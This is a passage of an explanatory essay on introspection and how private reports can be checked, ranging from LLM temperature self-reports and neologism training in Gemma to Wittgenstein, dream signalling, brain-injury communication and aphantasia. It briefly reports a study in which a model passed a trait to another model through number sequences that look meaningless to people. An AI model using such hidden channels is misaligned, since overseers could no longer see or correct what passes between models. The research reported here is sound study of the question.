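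Comșa and Shanahan offered a model's judgment of its own temperature as a minimal example of real introspection. When they asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature setting, it usually denied having one. They had more success when they asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and correctly answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and correctly answered "high". The temperature affected the report through the sentence. They presented these as illustrations and did not measure how often the model was right.

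But a person who read the second sentence might also have guessed that the temperature was high. Song and colleagues suspected that the models were judging the style of the sentence, so they varied style and temperature independently. They asked four models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence. The subject was elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). They ran each request three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1.

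The models' answers varied with the kind of sentence they were asked to write. They nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence, even when the temperature was close to zero, and a low one after writing a factual sentence. Three of the four also answered "high" more often after writing about a fictional creature than after writing about an elephant.

In a second experiment, the researchers compared the models' reports about themselves with other models' judgments. They took the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, and had all four models judge each one, including the model that wrote it, given a description of the request that had produced it. The models' original reports on their own temperature were no more accurate than other models' judgments, and neither was better than chance.

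This is good evidence against using such reports to find out a model's temperature. It is weaker evidence against introspection in general, partly because the experiments date from June 2025 and partly because the software applies the temperature after the network has calculated its scores, so the setting is not in the hidden state when the model starts to write. The model might still have some private evidence after writing a few words, because it could detect that it had given them low probability. But a question about something in the hidden state would be a fairer test.

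The timing of the question also matters, because a model that has already written something can use its own text as evidence. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes a test designed to prevent this. In one version, researchers alter the model's internal computation and question it before it has written anything. In another, they let it finish a task, then remove the task and its answer from the text it sees before they question it.

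## How do private words and shared codes hide or reveal what a report means?

Even when a model answers before writing anything else, an observer can't check the answer without knowing what its words mean. The same problem can arise with people. Suppose the anxious man keeps a diary and writes "S" on certain days. "S" might name a sensation in a language that nobody else could ever learn, or it might belong to a code he shares with his wife. Or he might write the ordinary word "anxious" but use it for what most people would call excitement.

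### A word that only its user could understand

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein examined the idea of a language whose words would refer to sensations that only the speaker can know. Nobody else could learn it, whatever evidence they had. A diary in a personal code would not qualify, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains, because somebody could in principle decipher it. Wittgenstein argued that the language's inventor would not understand it either.

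His main example, in section 258, is a diary in which someone writes "S" whenever he has a certain recurring sensation. He can't define "S" in other words, because other people would understand them. So he concentrates on the sensation as he writes "S" and tries to memorize the connection. The next day he has a sensation and writes "S" again. What does he mean by it?

If the diarist says that "S" means the sensation he is having now, he can't be wrong, because whatever he is having counts as S, and an entry that can't be wrong doesn't record a fact. If he says that "S" means the kind of sensation he named yesterday, he needs a standard for which similarities matter, since any two sensations are alike in some ways and different in others. Concentrating on the first sensation did not supply one. English speakers broadly agree on what counts as another headache, but the diarist can't borrow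 their standards. Wittgenstein compares relying on memory of how "S" was used to buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

An observer has to resolve this difficulty before asking how reliable the diarist is, because the diarist has a hit rate only if having S differs from merely seeming to himself to have it.

The philosopher A. J. Ayer objected in 1954 that this standard would rule out public words too. Every check, he argued, ends with something that a person simply recognizes. A traveller who checks his train's departure time against a timetable still has to recognize the figures. If he can trust himself to do that, the diarist should be able to trust himself to recognize a sensation. Ayer also imagined a Robinson Crusoe, alone since infancy, who invents names for the things on his island and then for his own feelings.

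The usual reply is that the argument doesn't depend on distrusting memory. Even if the traveller misremembers the timetable, a real timetable exists. But it is doubtful whether the diarist ever gave "S" a meaning, and a later memory of having done so can't supply one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the argument doesn't rule out Crusoe having a language. He lives in a world that exists independently of his impressions, so he can use a bird's name rightly or wrongly, and a visitor could learn the name from him.

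This answers Ayer's point about memory, but a defender of private language can still insist that the diarist picked out a definite kind of sensation, even if nobody could ever establish which. *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* argues that, while there may well be facts about the external world that nobody can ever discover, it is much stranger to suppose that words differ in meaning in ways their own speakers could never detect. That seems a good reason to side with Wittgenstein, though it isn't a proof, and philosophers still disagree about what he was trying to show. Saul Kripke argued in 1982 that the problem extends to every word. On his reading, nothing in a person's past determines that by "plus" she meant addition and not some odd rule that has given the same sums so far. She counts as meaning addition because her community accepts that she uses the word as they do.

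### Beetles and blood pressure

People learn words such as "pain" and "anxious" from each other, so these words are not private in Wittgenstein's sense. When a child falls over and cries, her parents teach her to say that it hurts. In section 293, Wittgenstein imagines that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle", and nobody can look into anyone else's box. *Private language argument* explains that the contents of the box play no part in the use of the word. People could have different things in their boxes and still talk about beetles.

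Wittgenstein rejects the view that each of us gives the word "pain" its meaning by attaching it to an object no one else can see. He does not deny that people have pains. If he is right, a doctor can understand a patient who says his knee hurts, even though she can't feel his pain. She may still doubt whether he is honest or has judged the pain correctly.

In section 270, Wittgenstein returns to the diary and gives "S" a use. The diarist discovers that whenever he writes "S", a manometer, an instrument that measures pressure, shows that his blood pressure has risen. He can therefore tell that it is rising without looking at the instrument, and other people can count how often he is right. But "S" is then no longer private, and means something like "my blood pressure is rising" or the sensation that goes with it. Even if the sensation were different every time without anyone noticing, he could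 go on writing "S" at the right moments, and nobody, including him, would have anything to correct.

The manometer example also shows a limit of calibration. Someone who compares the anxious man's answers with his heart rate can learn how well "anxious" predicts a fast heartbeat, but she needs some other reason to think that a fast heartbeat indicates anxiety.

### A code known to a few

A code is much less mysterious, because some fact determines what its signals mean. Suppose the man puts a red, blue, green or yellow magnet on the fridge to show his wife whether he is anxious, bored, angry or calm. She sees the colour and decides whether to leave him alone, suggest a walk or ask him what is wrong. The philosopher David Lewis analysed arrangements like this in 1969, and they are now called Lewis signalling games. The sender knows the state of the world, the receiver sees only the signal,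 and both benefit if the receiver does what suits the state.

Lewis regarded such a code as a convention, which in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view is an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. Any colour could stand for any mood, but once the couple have settled on a code, neither has a reason to depart from it while the other keeps to it. They may not need to discuss the code to settle on it. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes a version of the signaling game in which the signals start with no meaning, and sender and receiver learn by repeating whatever earned a reward. With two states and two signals, they could end up with either of two codes that work equally well.

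According to *A Tree Formulation for Signaling Games*, there are m!/(m − n)! possible codes for n states and m signals if each state has its own signal. With four moods and four colours, the man can choose any of four colours for anxiety, any of the remaining three for boredom, and so on, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 codes.

Suppose the couple have a lodger who sees the magnets but knows nothing about the code. If the four moods are equally common, each colour will be on the fridge about a quarter of the time under any of the 24 codes. Even with ten years of records, the lodger couldn't tell which code the couple use. This is another failure of identifiability, as in the case of the man whose yes answers could not reveal how often he was anxious.

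The lodger can learn more about the code from a few examples in which he knows both the mood and the colour than from the ten years of records. If he learns that the man was anxious on a day when the magnet was red, 6 codes remain. A second pair, with a different mood, leaves 2. A third leaves 1, because the last colour must go with the last mood. This assumes that the man never misjudges his mood or picks up the wrong magnet. If he sometimes does, the lodger will need to see each pair several times.

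The lodger might also work out the code without any pairs. If he knew the man was calm on most days and hardly ever angry, he could match the most common colour to calm and the rarest to anger. Or he could watch how the wife reacts to each colour. But once he has worked out the code, he knows only what the man is claiming. To find out whether the claims are true, he needs to ask questions whose answers he already knows. In the most impressive uses of agreed codes, researchers have asked such questions of people who seemed unable to answer.

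### Answers from inside a dream

People usually describe their dreams after waking, when they have forgotten or distorted much of what happened. A lucid dreamer knows that she is dreaming and may remember instructions she received before falling asleep. Most of her muscles are paralysed during REM sleep, the stage in which most lucid dreams occur. But *On Moving the Eyes to Flag Lucid Dreaming* (Mota-Rolim, 2020) explains that the paralysis spares the eye muscles, so she can signal to researchers during the dream with eye movements they agreed on beforehand.

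Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, used such signals to question sleeping people. Four laboratories, in the United States, Germany, France and the Netherlands, tested 36 participants, using electrodes to record their brain activity and their eye or facial movements. Most questions were simple sums, and dreamers could answer by moving their eyes from left to right and back that many times. The German team sent its sums in Morse code, as flashes or beeps. A French participant answered yes by tensing a muscle used for smiling, and no by tensing one used for frowning.

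One of the American participants, a 19-year-old, had previously had only two lucid dreams. During a 90-minute nap, he moved his eyes from side to side three times to show that he knew he was dreaming. The researchers asked him for 8 minus 6. Within three seconds he moved his eyes from side to side twice, and he gave the same answer when they repeated the question.

Eye movements are common in REM sleep, so the researchers had to avoid mistaking random twitches for answers. Three raters who didn't know which answers to expect examined the recordings independently. The researchers accepted an eye-signal count only if three of four ratings agreed, counting their own as the fourth. Three sleep specialists who didn't know when the questions came also judged whether each participant was in REM sleep.

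The researchers made 158 attempts to communicate with participants who had signalled that they were dreaming. They received 29 correct answers (18.4%) and 5 wrong ones (3.2%). Participants didn't respond in about 60% of attempts, and in most of the rest the raters couldn't agree on the response. The researchers also asked 379 questions during REM sleep when participants showed no sign of a lucid dream, and received one correct answer and one wrong one. The sums had at least four possible answers, so someone guessing would have been wrong about three times as often as right. The 29 correct answers can't plausibly be accidents, but they all came from six people.

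A correct answer to "8 minus 6" shows that the dreamer heard the question, did the sum and knew the code, but not that she would be right about the contents of her dream, which nobody can check against a known answer. Signalled answers can still expose mistakes in the reports people give on waking. Some participants later remembered a different sum from the one the researchers had asked, or a different answer from the one they had signalled. A German participant correctly answered "4 minus 0" with four eye movements, then said after waking that the question had been "4 plus 0". Both sums equal 4, so his answer can't show whether he misheard the question in the dream or misremembered it afterwards.

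Researchers can check some claims about dream content with a second kind of measurement. *The new science of sleep* describes an experiment in which lucid dreamers in a brain scanner used eye movements to signal when they were about to clench their left or right hand in the dream. The researchers compared the dreamers' brain activity at those moments with the activity during real clenching and found them clearly similar.

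It remains unclear how far these results apply to ordinary dreams. Mota-Rolim doubts whether people can move their eyes deliberately in pure REM sleep, and notes that brain recordings suggest lucid dreaming may be a mixture of REM sleep and waking.

### Answers from patients who cannot move

A severe brain injury can leave a patient unable to respond to anything a doctor asks. *Can she hear me?* points out that, for a long time, bodily movement was the only reliable sign that such a patient was following what doctors said. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow in the brain, gave doctors another. Imagining a game of tennis and imagining a walk through one's home activate different brain regions, so a patient who can do both on request can use one to answer yes and the other to answer no.

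Martin Monti and colleagues tried this in a 2010 study. They asked 54 patients with severe brain injuries to imagine the two activities, and 5 produced the appropriate brain activity. The researchers then told one of the five to use one kind of imagery for yes and the other for no, and asked him six factual questions about his life, such as whether his father had a particular name. His brain activity matched the correct answer on five questions, and there was too little activity to interpret on the sixth. Someone guessing would get five yes-or-no questions right about 3% of the time. Doctors had been unable to communicate with him at his bedside.

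The study tested very few people's answers, but later research suggests that many more patients might be able to follow instructions. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) examined 353 patients at six centres, 241 of whom showed no visible response to commands. The researchers asked patients to do things such as imagine playing tennis or open and close a hand, and looked for the corresponding brain activity with fMRI, with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, or with both. They found it in 60 of the 241, or 25%. These tests showed whether patients could follow a command, but not whether they could use a code to answer questions, which also requires remembering which kind of imagery means yes.

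The other 112 patients could visibly follow commands, so they served as a check on the test. The scans and recordings detected a response in only 43 of them, or 38%. The test misses many people who understand what a doctor is asking, because the researchers set a strict standard to avoid false alarms and the tasks require several minutes of concentration.

A positive result is therefore much stronger evidence than a negative one. Suppose a doctor thinks it is 50% likely that a patient can follow commands, and the test has a hit rate of 38% and an assumed false-alarm rate of 5%. A positive result would raise the probability to about 88%, but a negative one would lower it only to about 39%, so a patient whose scan shows nothing may still be able to follow commands.

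The 25% also calls for caution. It combines results from six centres that ranged from 2% to 45% and came from different tasks and kinds of patients. Among patients who had both tests, fMRI and EEG agreed hardly more often than expected by chance. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness may come and go between tests, or that the two methods measure different things. Two tests would also rarely agree if both detected the same ability but each missed most of the people who had it.

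### A public word used in a personal way

Observers know there is a code to learn when someone reports with eye movements or magnets. But if the man tells his friends he is "anxious" when he means excited, they will think they have understood him. His wife may have noticed that he says it before parties he has been looking forward to, so she can work out his meaning from what he does. Language models might also use ordinary words in unusual ways, both in their chains of thought and in their answers.

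In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a model a new word whose meaning they controlled, then asked the model what the word meant and tested its answer. They used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model with public weights.

A language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added an invented word to Gemma's vocabulary and initially gave it the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate". They added "Give me a [new word] answer" to 700 questions and paired them with answers that shared some property, such as being one sentence long. Training adjusted only the new word's embedding, to make these answers more likely and Gemma's usual answers less likely. Nothing in the training examples described the property.

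Next, they asked Gemma to explain the word by listing synonyms or by answering a set of questions, such as what kind of response the word describes. For example, Gemma said that a word trained on incorrect answers stood for "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt."

Finally, Hewitt and colleagues replaced the invented word in the request with Gemma's explanation of it, a test they call plug-in evaluation. If the explanation is good, it should change the answers in the same way as the word did. Like Wittgenstein's manometer, the test gives observers something public to compare with the word.

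The method began when researchers trained a word on single-sentence answers and Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for it. Hewitt reports in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that they first took this for a failure, because they had hoped for something like "short" or "concise". But when they asked Gemma to "Give me a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked this way for a tiramisu recipe, it listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, and added "Repeat." "Lack" also shortened the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

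Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect models as the invented word does, but seem to people to be unrelated to it. An observer who judged Gemma's explanations by their plausibility would have rejected "lack". Similarly, an observer would find it hard to recognize a flattering answer from the synonym "unrivaled", which had a smaller effect in the expected direction.

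Models can also influence each other through material that looks meaningless to people. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model with a trait, such as a preference for owls, could pass it on to another model trained on number sequences the first model had generated. They observed this when both models came from the same original model, but not when they came from different ones.

Hewitt and colleagues tested seven properties. For each, they measured the difference between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples, then calculated how much of that difference the invented word, a long description and the best single synonym each removed. A score of 100% means the new answers matched the training examples on that property.

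| Property of the answers | Invented word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Incorrect | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did almost as well as the invented words on average, 83% against 92%. But the description clearly failed for the word trained on answers that used "like" unusually often. It produced only 32% of the effect, while the word itself produced the full effect.

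A description can score high without capturing the whole meaning. The description of incorrect answers included, among other things, instructions for Gemma to reply with a random word or a string of characters and to avoid complete sentences. These instructions made Gemma's answers even more incorrect than the training examples, which is why the description scored 127%. But incorrect answers can also be confident, complete sentences, and the description would not lead anyone to expect those.

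The descriptions were also partly the work of another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which read Gemma's answers to the questionnaire, with and without the invented word, and summarized them as a single instruction. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that with "like", Gemini may have noticed how often Gemma used the word in its answers instead of relying on anything Gemma said about it. The same could have happened with other properties. If Gemma answers every question in a few words, an outsider can guess that the invented word means "short" without believing anything Gemma says.

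Plug-in evaluation can therefore show that a description works, but not that it relied on information an outsider could not have worked out. To test that, researchers could show another model the answers that the invented word produces, ask it to describe them, and check whether its description works as well as Gemma's.

Such a comparison would be most interesting for properties that people have no word for. In another experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on answers to which a Gemini model assigned a higher probability than to its usual answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the request used the invented word, but only 28% when it included five examples instead. A person reading the examples might not be able to tell what they had in common.

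## Can science use evidence that only one person can gather?

Early experimental psychologists had to deal with reporters who might be wrong and words that might not mean the same thing to everyone. They tried to solve both problems by training the reporters.

### Trained introspectors who disagreed

Wilhelm Wundt, who opened a psychology laboratory in Leipzig in 1879, thought introspection was suitable for studying simple things such as sensations but not thinking. His follower Edward Titchener, at Cornell, wanted to study thinking too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Mental Imagery*, Titchener knew Wundt's reasons but believed that trained introspectors could avoid the pitfalls. Oswald Külpe and his students in Würzburg also studied thought by introspection but reached a different conclusion from Titchener's about what thought contains.

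You can immediately say whether a whale is heavier than a horse, but do you picture either animal when you do? Titchener held that thoughts consist of sensations and images, including faint images of bodily movement, so a careful introspector should always find some. The Würzburg introspectors reported thoughts that contained no images. Wundt also rejected their claim, though *Experience and Theory as Determinants of Attitudes toward Mental Representation* notes that his grounds were quite different from Titchener's.

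Titchener could explain away the Würzburg results by saying that the introspectors there had missed the faintest images, and the Würzburg researchers could explain away his by saying that he had trained his own people to find images everywhere. Using several introspectors in each laboratory didn't help, because people trained together might make the same mistakes. A blog post, *Imageless Thought* (2006), describes a long, inconclusive squabble that discredited introspection, after which psychologists largely gave it up as a research method.

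The two camps may have had the same experiences. The post describes a 1993 argument by the psychologists Christy Monson and Russell Hurlburt that introspectors on both sides were reporting the same thing. Some of the disagreement was certainly about words. James Angell's 1911 article *Imageless Thought* quotes the philosopher G. F. Stout, who thought that grasping a meaning was a distinct kind of consciousness but accepted that a sensation or image could accompany it. "Imageless" could therefore describe either part of a thought or all of it, and Angell complained that supporters of imageless thought kept quoting Stout as if he had never explained this. In *The Schema of Introspection* (1912), Titchener called even the word "introspection" "highly equivocal".

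Nearly a century later, *Unsymbolized thinking* (Hurlburt and Akhter, 2008) described thoughts that people experience without words or images. These reports are the same kind of evidence that failed to settle the matter the first time, although they appear to support Würzburg.

### Must a scientific method be public?

One response to such disputes is to insist on public methods, meaning methods that different investigators can use and that lead them to agree. In *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness*, Alvin Goldman (1997) argues that this traditional requirement is wrong and should be abandoned. It appears to rule out introspection, yet cognitive scientists regularly rely on what their subjects report, especially when they study consciousness.

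Blindsight shows the appeal of using private reports as evidence. After damage to the primary visual cortex, some patients can detect, locate and even identify things that they say they can't see. If researchers ignored what the patients said, they would find only that these people have rather poor vision, and would miss the mismatch between what the patients can do and what they report seeing.

Goldman also rejects a weaker requirement, that researchers may use a private method only if they have public evidence of its reliability. In his favour, it seems unfair to demand an entirely independent test of introspection, since nobody can test eyesight without looking at something, or memory without remembering something. But other people can at least check what one person sees by looking for themselves, and they can't check her headache that way.

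Blindsight also shows the problem with dropping both requirements. McKilliam points out that researchers still disagree about whether blindsight patients see unconsciously or have a degraded form of conscious vision that they don't acknowledge. Anyone who simply accepts the patients' denials has assumed that their vision is unconscious. Piccinini (2010) writes in *Scientific Methods Must Be Public, and Descriptive Experience Sampling Qualifies* that, on Goldman's view, an observer can reject a report only if the subject has contradicted herself. That test would accept many worthless reporters, and it would reject useful ones because people who describe their experience in detail often contradict themselves. When a subject does so, Piccinini thinks the investigator should ask more questions and look for other evidence.

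Piccinini keeps the publicity requirement and argues that research with introspective reports satisfies it. He defines a method as public if different investigators can apply it to the same questions and get the same data when they do. His example of a private method is a recipe for seeing auras. You stand someone against a white background and stare hard at the middle of their forehead for at least 30 seconds, and a coloured halo is supposed to appear at the edge of your vision. Most people who try this see nothing. A lone astronomer who records an event nobody else saw is in a better position, because other skilled observers would have recorded it if they had been watching.

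Piccinini argues that the anxious man, unlike the aura-watcher, is more like an instrument that measures itself than a scientific observer. The observers are the scientists who question him. Nobody else can find his anxiety by looking inward, but two scientists can ask whether he is anxious, and both will write down "yes". In a passage that Piccinini quotes under *First-person Data vs. Sense Data*, Goldman treats the private event itself as evidence. For Piccinini, the evidence is what the scientists record, which anyone can inspect.

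This makes publicity easy to achieve, perhaps too easy. Ten scientists could interview the same aura-watcher and all record that she saw a purple halo. Their records would agree but provide no information about auras. Piccinini can answer that nobody has found anything else that goes with the halos, so she has failed validation as an instrument. That seems correct, but it means that whether a report counts as evidence depends mostly on validation, which public records only make possible.

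His best example of validation is a woman called Fran, whom Hurlburt studied with a method called descriptive experience sampling. The subject carries a beeper that sounds at random moments, notes what she was experiencing just before each beep, and discusses her notes with an interviewer the next day. Fran's reports led Hurlburt to conclude that she could have up to ten mental images at once, that they could last for hours or days, and that she didn't experience one part of a scene as a figure against a background. Hurlburt predicted that ambiguous drawings, such as the one that can be seen as a vase or two faces, would not flip back and forth for her as they do for most people. He tested this and was right. She also used to watch three televisions at once, and could count money while taking part in one conversation and listening to another.

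A successful prediction is stronger evidence than a plausible story, but Fran has to report whether a drawing flips, so that test relied partly on the same reporter. The three televisions show what she liked to have on, but she might have followed only one of them. A quiz on all three programmes would have been more convincing.

### Recording a report without believing it

Daniel Dennett proposed a more cautious method called heterophenomenology, roughly the study of someone else's experience. The investigator records what the subject says and treats it as an account of what she believes about her own experience. The investigator does not yet judge whether those beliefs are true. Dennett compares this to reading a novel, where a reader can establish the colour of the hero's coat without claiming that the hero existed. The investigator then tries to explain why the subject believes what she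 does.

Dennett's main argument is that studying people's beliefs about their experiences leaves nothing out. If people have experiences that they don't believe they have, those experiences are as inaccessible to them as to anyone else. If they believe they have experiences that they don't have, the belief is what needs explaining. Suppose a man says he is anxious. People who disagree about introspection can still agree that he believes this, and the explanation for his belief may turn out to be anxiety, a deadline or too much coffee.

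The method would have suited the imageless-thought dispute. The investigators could have recorded that one group believed its thoughts always contained images and the other didn't, then looked for causes of the difference in how each group was trained. The method is less satisfactory when someone has to act on a report. A doctor deciding whether a patient needs more painkillers needs to know more than what the patient believes. *How to Improve on Heterophenomenology* (Piccinini, 2010) proposes six changes to Dennett's method, including giving up its neutrality about whether reports are true. That neutrality could still be a sensible first step, but an investigator who wants to use the man's answers as evidence of anxiety will eventually need to know how often they are right.

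### How anyone checked the first thermometer

You would normally find out how often an instrument is right by comparing it with one you already trust. The first instrument of its kind can't be checked this way. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang shows how scientists dealt with this problem.

The earliest devices, called thermoscopes, showed that one thing was hotter than another but not by how much. People had reason to trust them because they mostly agreed with what the skin felt. Scientists then needed fixed points to put numbers on the scale, such as the temperatures at which water freezes and boils. But they did not yet have a reliable thermometer to check that water always boils at the same temperature. Readings in boiling water varied with the vessel and the manner of boiling, and the steam above the water turned out to be steadier.

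Fixed points still left the middle of the scale uncertain. A mark halfway between freezing and boiling shows 50 degrees only if the mercury expands evenly as it warms, and testing this seems to require another thermometer already known to be accurate. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress without one by comparing thermometers of the same type with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers gave nearly the same readings even when he filled them with air at different densities. This was a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it didn't prove that they were accurate.

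Regnault relied on an assumption that Chang calls the principle of single value: a thing has only one temperature at a time. If two thermometers in the same bath give different readings, at least one must be wrong. The same assumption lets people use thermometers to correct their sense of touch, even though touch first gave them reason to trust thermometers. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The two sensations can't both be right, and a thermometer shows that the water has a uniform temperature.

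The philosopher Matthias Michel, whose argument McKilliam discusses, concludes from this history that researchers can correct introspective reports without a perfect measure of consciousness. They can compare the reports with another imperfect measure, such as how well a person can tell two stimuli apart. This fits what we know about medical tests, where comparing the results of several fallible tests can show how often each is wrong, if their errors are independent.

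McKilliam thinks Michel has missed the sceptics' main concern, which is whether we have any reason to believe that telling stimuli apart has anything to do with being conscious of them. Perhaps our only reason is that each of us has noticed the connection in our own case, by introspection. Morten Overgaard and Kristian Sandberg conclude that a measure justified in this way can't be more precise than the introspection it came from. Thermometers seem to be a counterexample, since they became far more precise than skin. But McKilliam argues that the comparison gives only limited help. When a bucket of water feels warm to one hand and cold to the other, the sensations conflict because both hands are in the same water. If one person reports vivid images and another reports none, both could be right, since they have different minds.

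### Does introspection have any fixed points?

The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine has compared introspective reports with the stages in the development of thermometers, and she thinks the reports get stuck at the first stage. She grants that people can usually say which of two experiences is clearer. This makes their reports like thermoscopes, early instruments that showed whether one thing was hotter than another but had no numerical scale. The problem arises when researchers want a rating of 1, or "no experience", to mean the same thing in every experiment.

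In a hypothetical example from Irvine, a screen shows a triangle for 50 milliseconds. In one task, you say whether anything appeared. In another, you say whether it was a triangle or a square. After each answer, you rate how clear your experience was from 1 to 5. The first task is easier, so you will probably feel more confident and give the triangle a higher rating, although the flash was identical. Experiments support the general pattern that people's ratings of their experience vary with the difficulty of the task and with how well they are doing. In a 2004 study, Thomas Ramsøy and Overgaard let participants develop their own scale, and its lowest category was one in which every answer felt like "mere guessing". Such a scale may measure confidence as much as clarity.

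The experience itself might change, perhaps because people look harder when the task is harder, but that possibility doesn't give researchers a fixed point. Scientists could expect steam to stay the same, whereas nobody knows which experiences should receive the same rating. Some questions about experience may not even have a single correct answer. If you picture a house and I ask how many windows it has, your image may not have a definite number. In that case, an inconsistent answer doesn't show that you have described the image badly.

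Irvine also argues that there is a problem with comparing reports with other measures. Researchers must first choose a measure, and different theories of consciousness support different choices. If the reports conflict with the chosen measure, researchers usually reject the reports. If the two agree, the reports add little, because researchers would have believed the other measure anyway. She concludes that by the time researchers have validated introspective reports, they will already have answered the questions the reports were supposed to help with.

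Private reports could still be useful evidence if they could be checked in one setting and then relied on in another, as a thermometer tested in a laboratory can be relied on up a mountain. Irvine argues that reports are so sensitive to instructions, training, motivation and the particular person that accuracy on one task is a poor guide to accuracy on the next. The disagreement is therefore about how far measured accuracy carries over, which must depend on the question. Her case is strong for the boundary between conscious and unconscious vision, where small changes in procedure can alter the result, but much weaker for whether someone is in severe pain.

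McKilliam's own answer to the sceptics is to look for regularities. Researchers find measures that tend to rise and fall together, propose a common cause, use it to make new predictions, and revise the proposal when those predictions fail. Once they have a well-supported pattern, they can treat a report that breaks it as a probable mistake. He calls this natural kind reasoning, and it resembles how the study of heat progressed. It may not satisfy someone who thinks people's minds differ enough that a true report could break the pattern.

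### Focusing binoculars and ordering pizza

Spener's central idea in *Calibrating Introspection* (2015) is that most people may get a good deal of feedback on their introspection, even though they never take part in an experiment on it. She starts from a task Goldman set in 2004, which was to find out under what conditions introspection succeeds and which kinds of judgment it gets right.

Spener's first example is a birdwatcher focusing a pair of binoculars. He judges whether things look fuzzy and turns the wheel until they look sharp. If he were usually wrong about how things looked to him, he would be bad at this. Another example is someone who chooses between a small and a large pizza by judging how hungry she feels, and a third is someone who notices that her thoughts are racing and slows down so that she can plan properly. Spener calls these introspection-reliant abilities. She proposes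 that we can reasonably treat an introspective judgment as knowledge when doing so helps to explain why a person has such an ability. The person doesn't have to be using the ability at the time, just as the birdwatcher can still focus binoculars when there are no birds to look at.

On this view, people have good reason for their confidence about their headaches and hunger. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has suggested that we are overconfident about our own experience because nobody corrects us. Spener replies that we learn of our mistakes all the time from the results of our actions. Someone who misjudges her hunger, for example, leaves pizza uneaten or finishes it and still wants more.

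The same feedback shows roughly how detailed the knowledge is. People can usually order about the right amount of food, but not exactly the right amount, so we have reason to trust them on whether they are very hungry, moderately hungry or not hungry. Their success at focusing binoculars gives us no reason to trust their opinion on how much of the visual field is sharp at once, because the answer makes no difference to the task. Spener thinks introspection is good at judgments about as detailed as the hunger ones, which are richer than "vivid pain now" but much less ambitious than the claims Titchener and his rivals disputed. By this standard, whether every thought involves an image was never a promising question for introspection, because no everyday ability depends on getting it right.

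Spener recognizes that her examples are open to other explanations. Someone might order a medium pizza because a medium has always been enough. The birdwatcher might only be judging something about the bird, namely whether he can make out its feathers, and an automatic focusing system can do the same job without introspection. Spener needs only some cases that introspection explains better, and she is happy to replace any example that fails to convince.

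An observer could help to decide the question, as in Morris and colleagues' study of hypothetical homes. A friend who knows when the woman last ate, how far she has walked and what she usually leaves on her plate could try ordering for her. If the woman chooses the right size more often than the friend, particularly on unusual days, her feeling of hunger probably gave her information that her history didn't. Spener doesn't report such a test, but it would check her argument by measurement.

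### People who report no mental images

When McKilliam imagines his house from the street, he has an experience a little like seeing it faintly, and most people he asks describe something similar. Others say they experience nothing visual at all, a condition the neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues named aphantasia in 2015. As in the imageless-thought dispute, one group reports images and another doesn't. The two groups might have different experiences, or they might describe the same experiences differently. Unlike in the earlier dispute, researchers now have tests that don't ask anyone to describe an image.

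One test of visual imagery uses binocular rivalry. If a device shows red stripes to one eye and green stripes to the other, people usually see one pattern at a time instead of a mixture. Many people are more likely to see the red pattern if they have just imagined it. In 2018 the psychologists Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson compared 15 people who said they had no visual imagery, a condition called aphantasia, with about 200 from the general population. Trying to imagine a pattern had almost no effect on which one the 15 saw. Participants still had to report which colour they saw, so the researchers included some displays that really were a mixture, to catch anyone who simply named the colour they had tried to imagine. In 2024 Keogh and Pearson reported similar results from more than 50 people with aphantasia.

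The other test measures the pupil, which is much harder to control deliberately. Pupils shrink in bright light, and in most people they are also slightly smaller when the person imagines something bright than when they imagine something dark. In 2022 Lachlan Kay, Keogh, Pearson and another colleague compared 42 people who had imagery with 18 who said they had none. The participants looked at bright or dark triangles and then tried to imagine them. The researchers found that imagined brightness affected pupil size in the first group, but they found no significant effect in the second. The second group's pupils did respond to the real triangles. They also widened when these participants were asked to imagine four triangles instead of one, as pupils tend to do with more effort. This widening makes it less likely that the participants just weren't trying.

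These results are good evidence that people who report no imagery differ from other people in more than how they talk. But both tests and the larger repetition of the first came from Pearson's laboratory. In an independent 2019 study, Nadine Dijkstra and colleagues found that imagining a pattern strongly affected what individual people saw afterwards. Some became more likely to see the imagined pattern and others less likely, so the average effect was weak. The researchers didn't test people with aphantasia, but if their finding is right, someone who doesn't show the usual effect in the rivalry test may still have good imagery.

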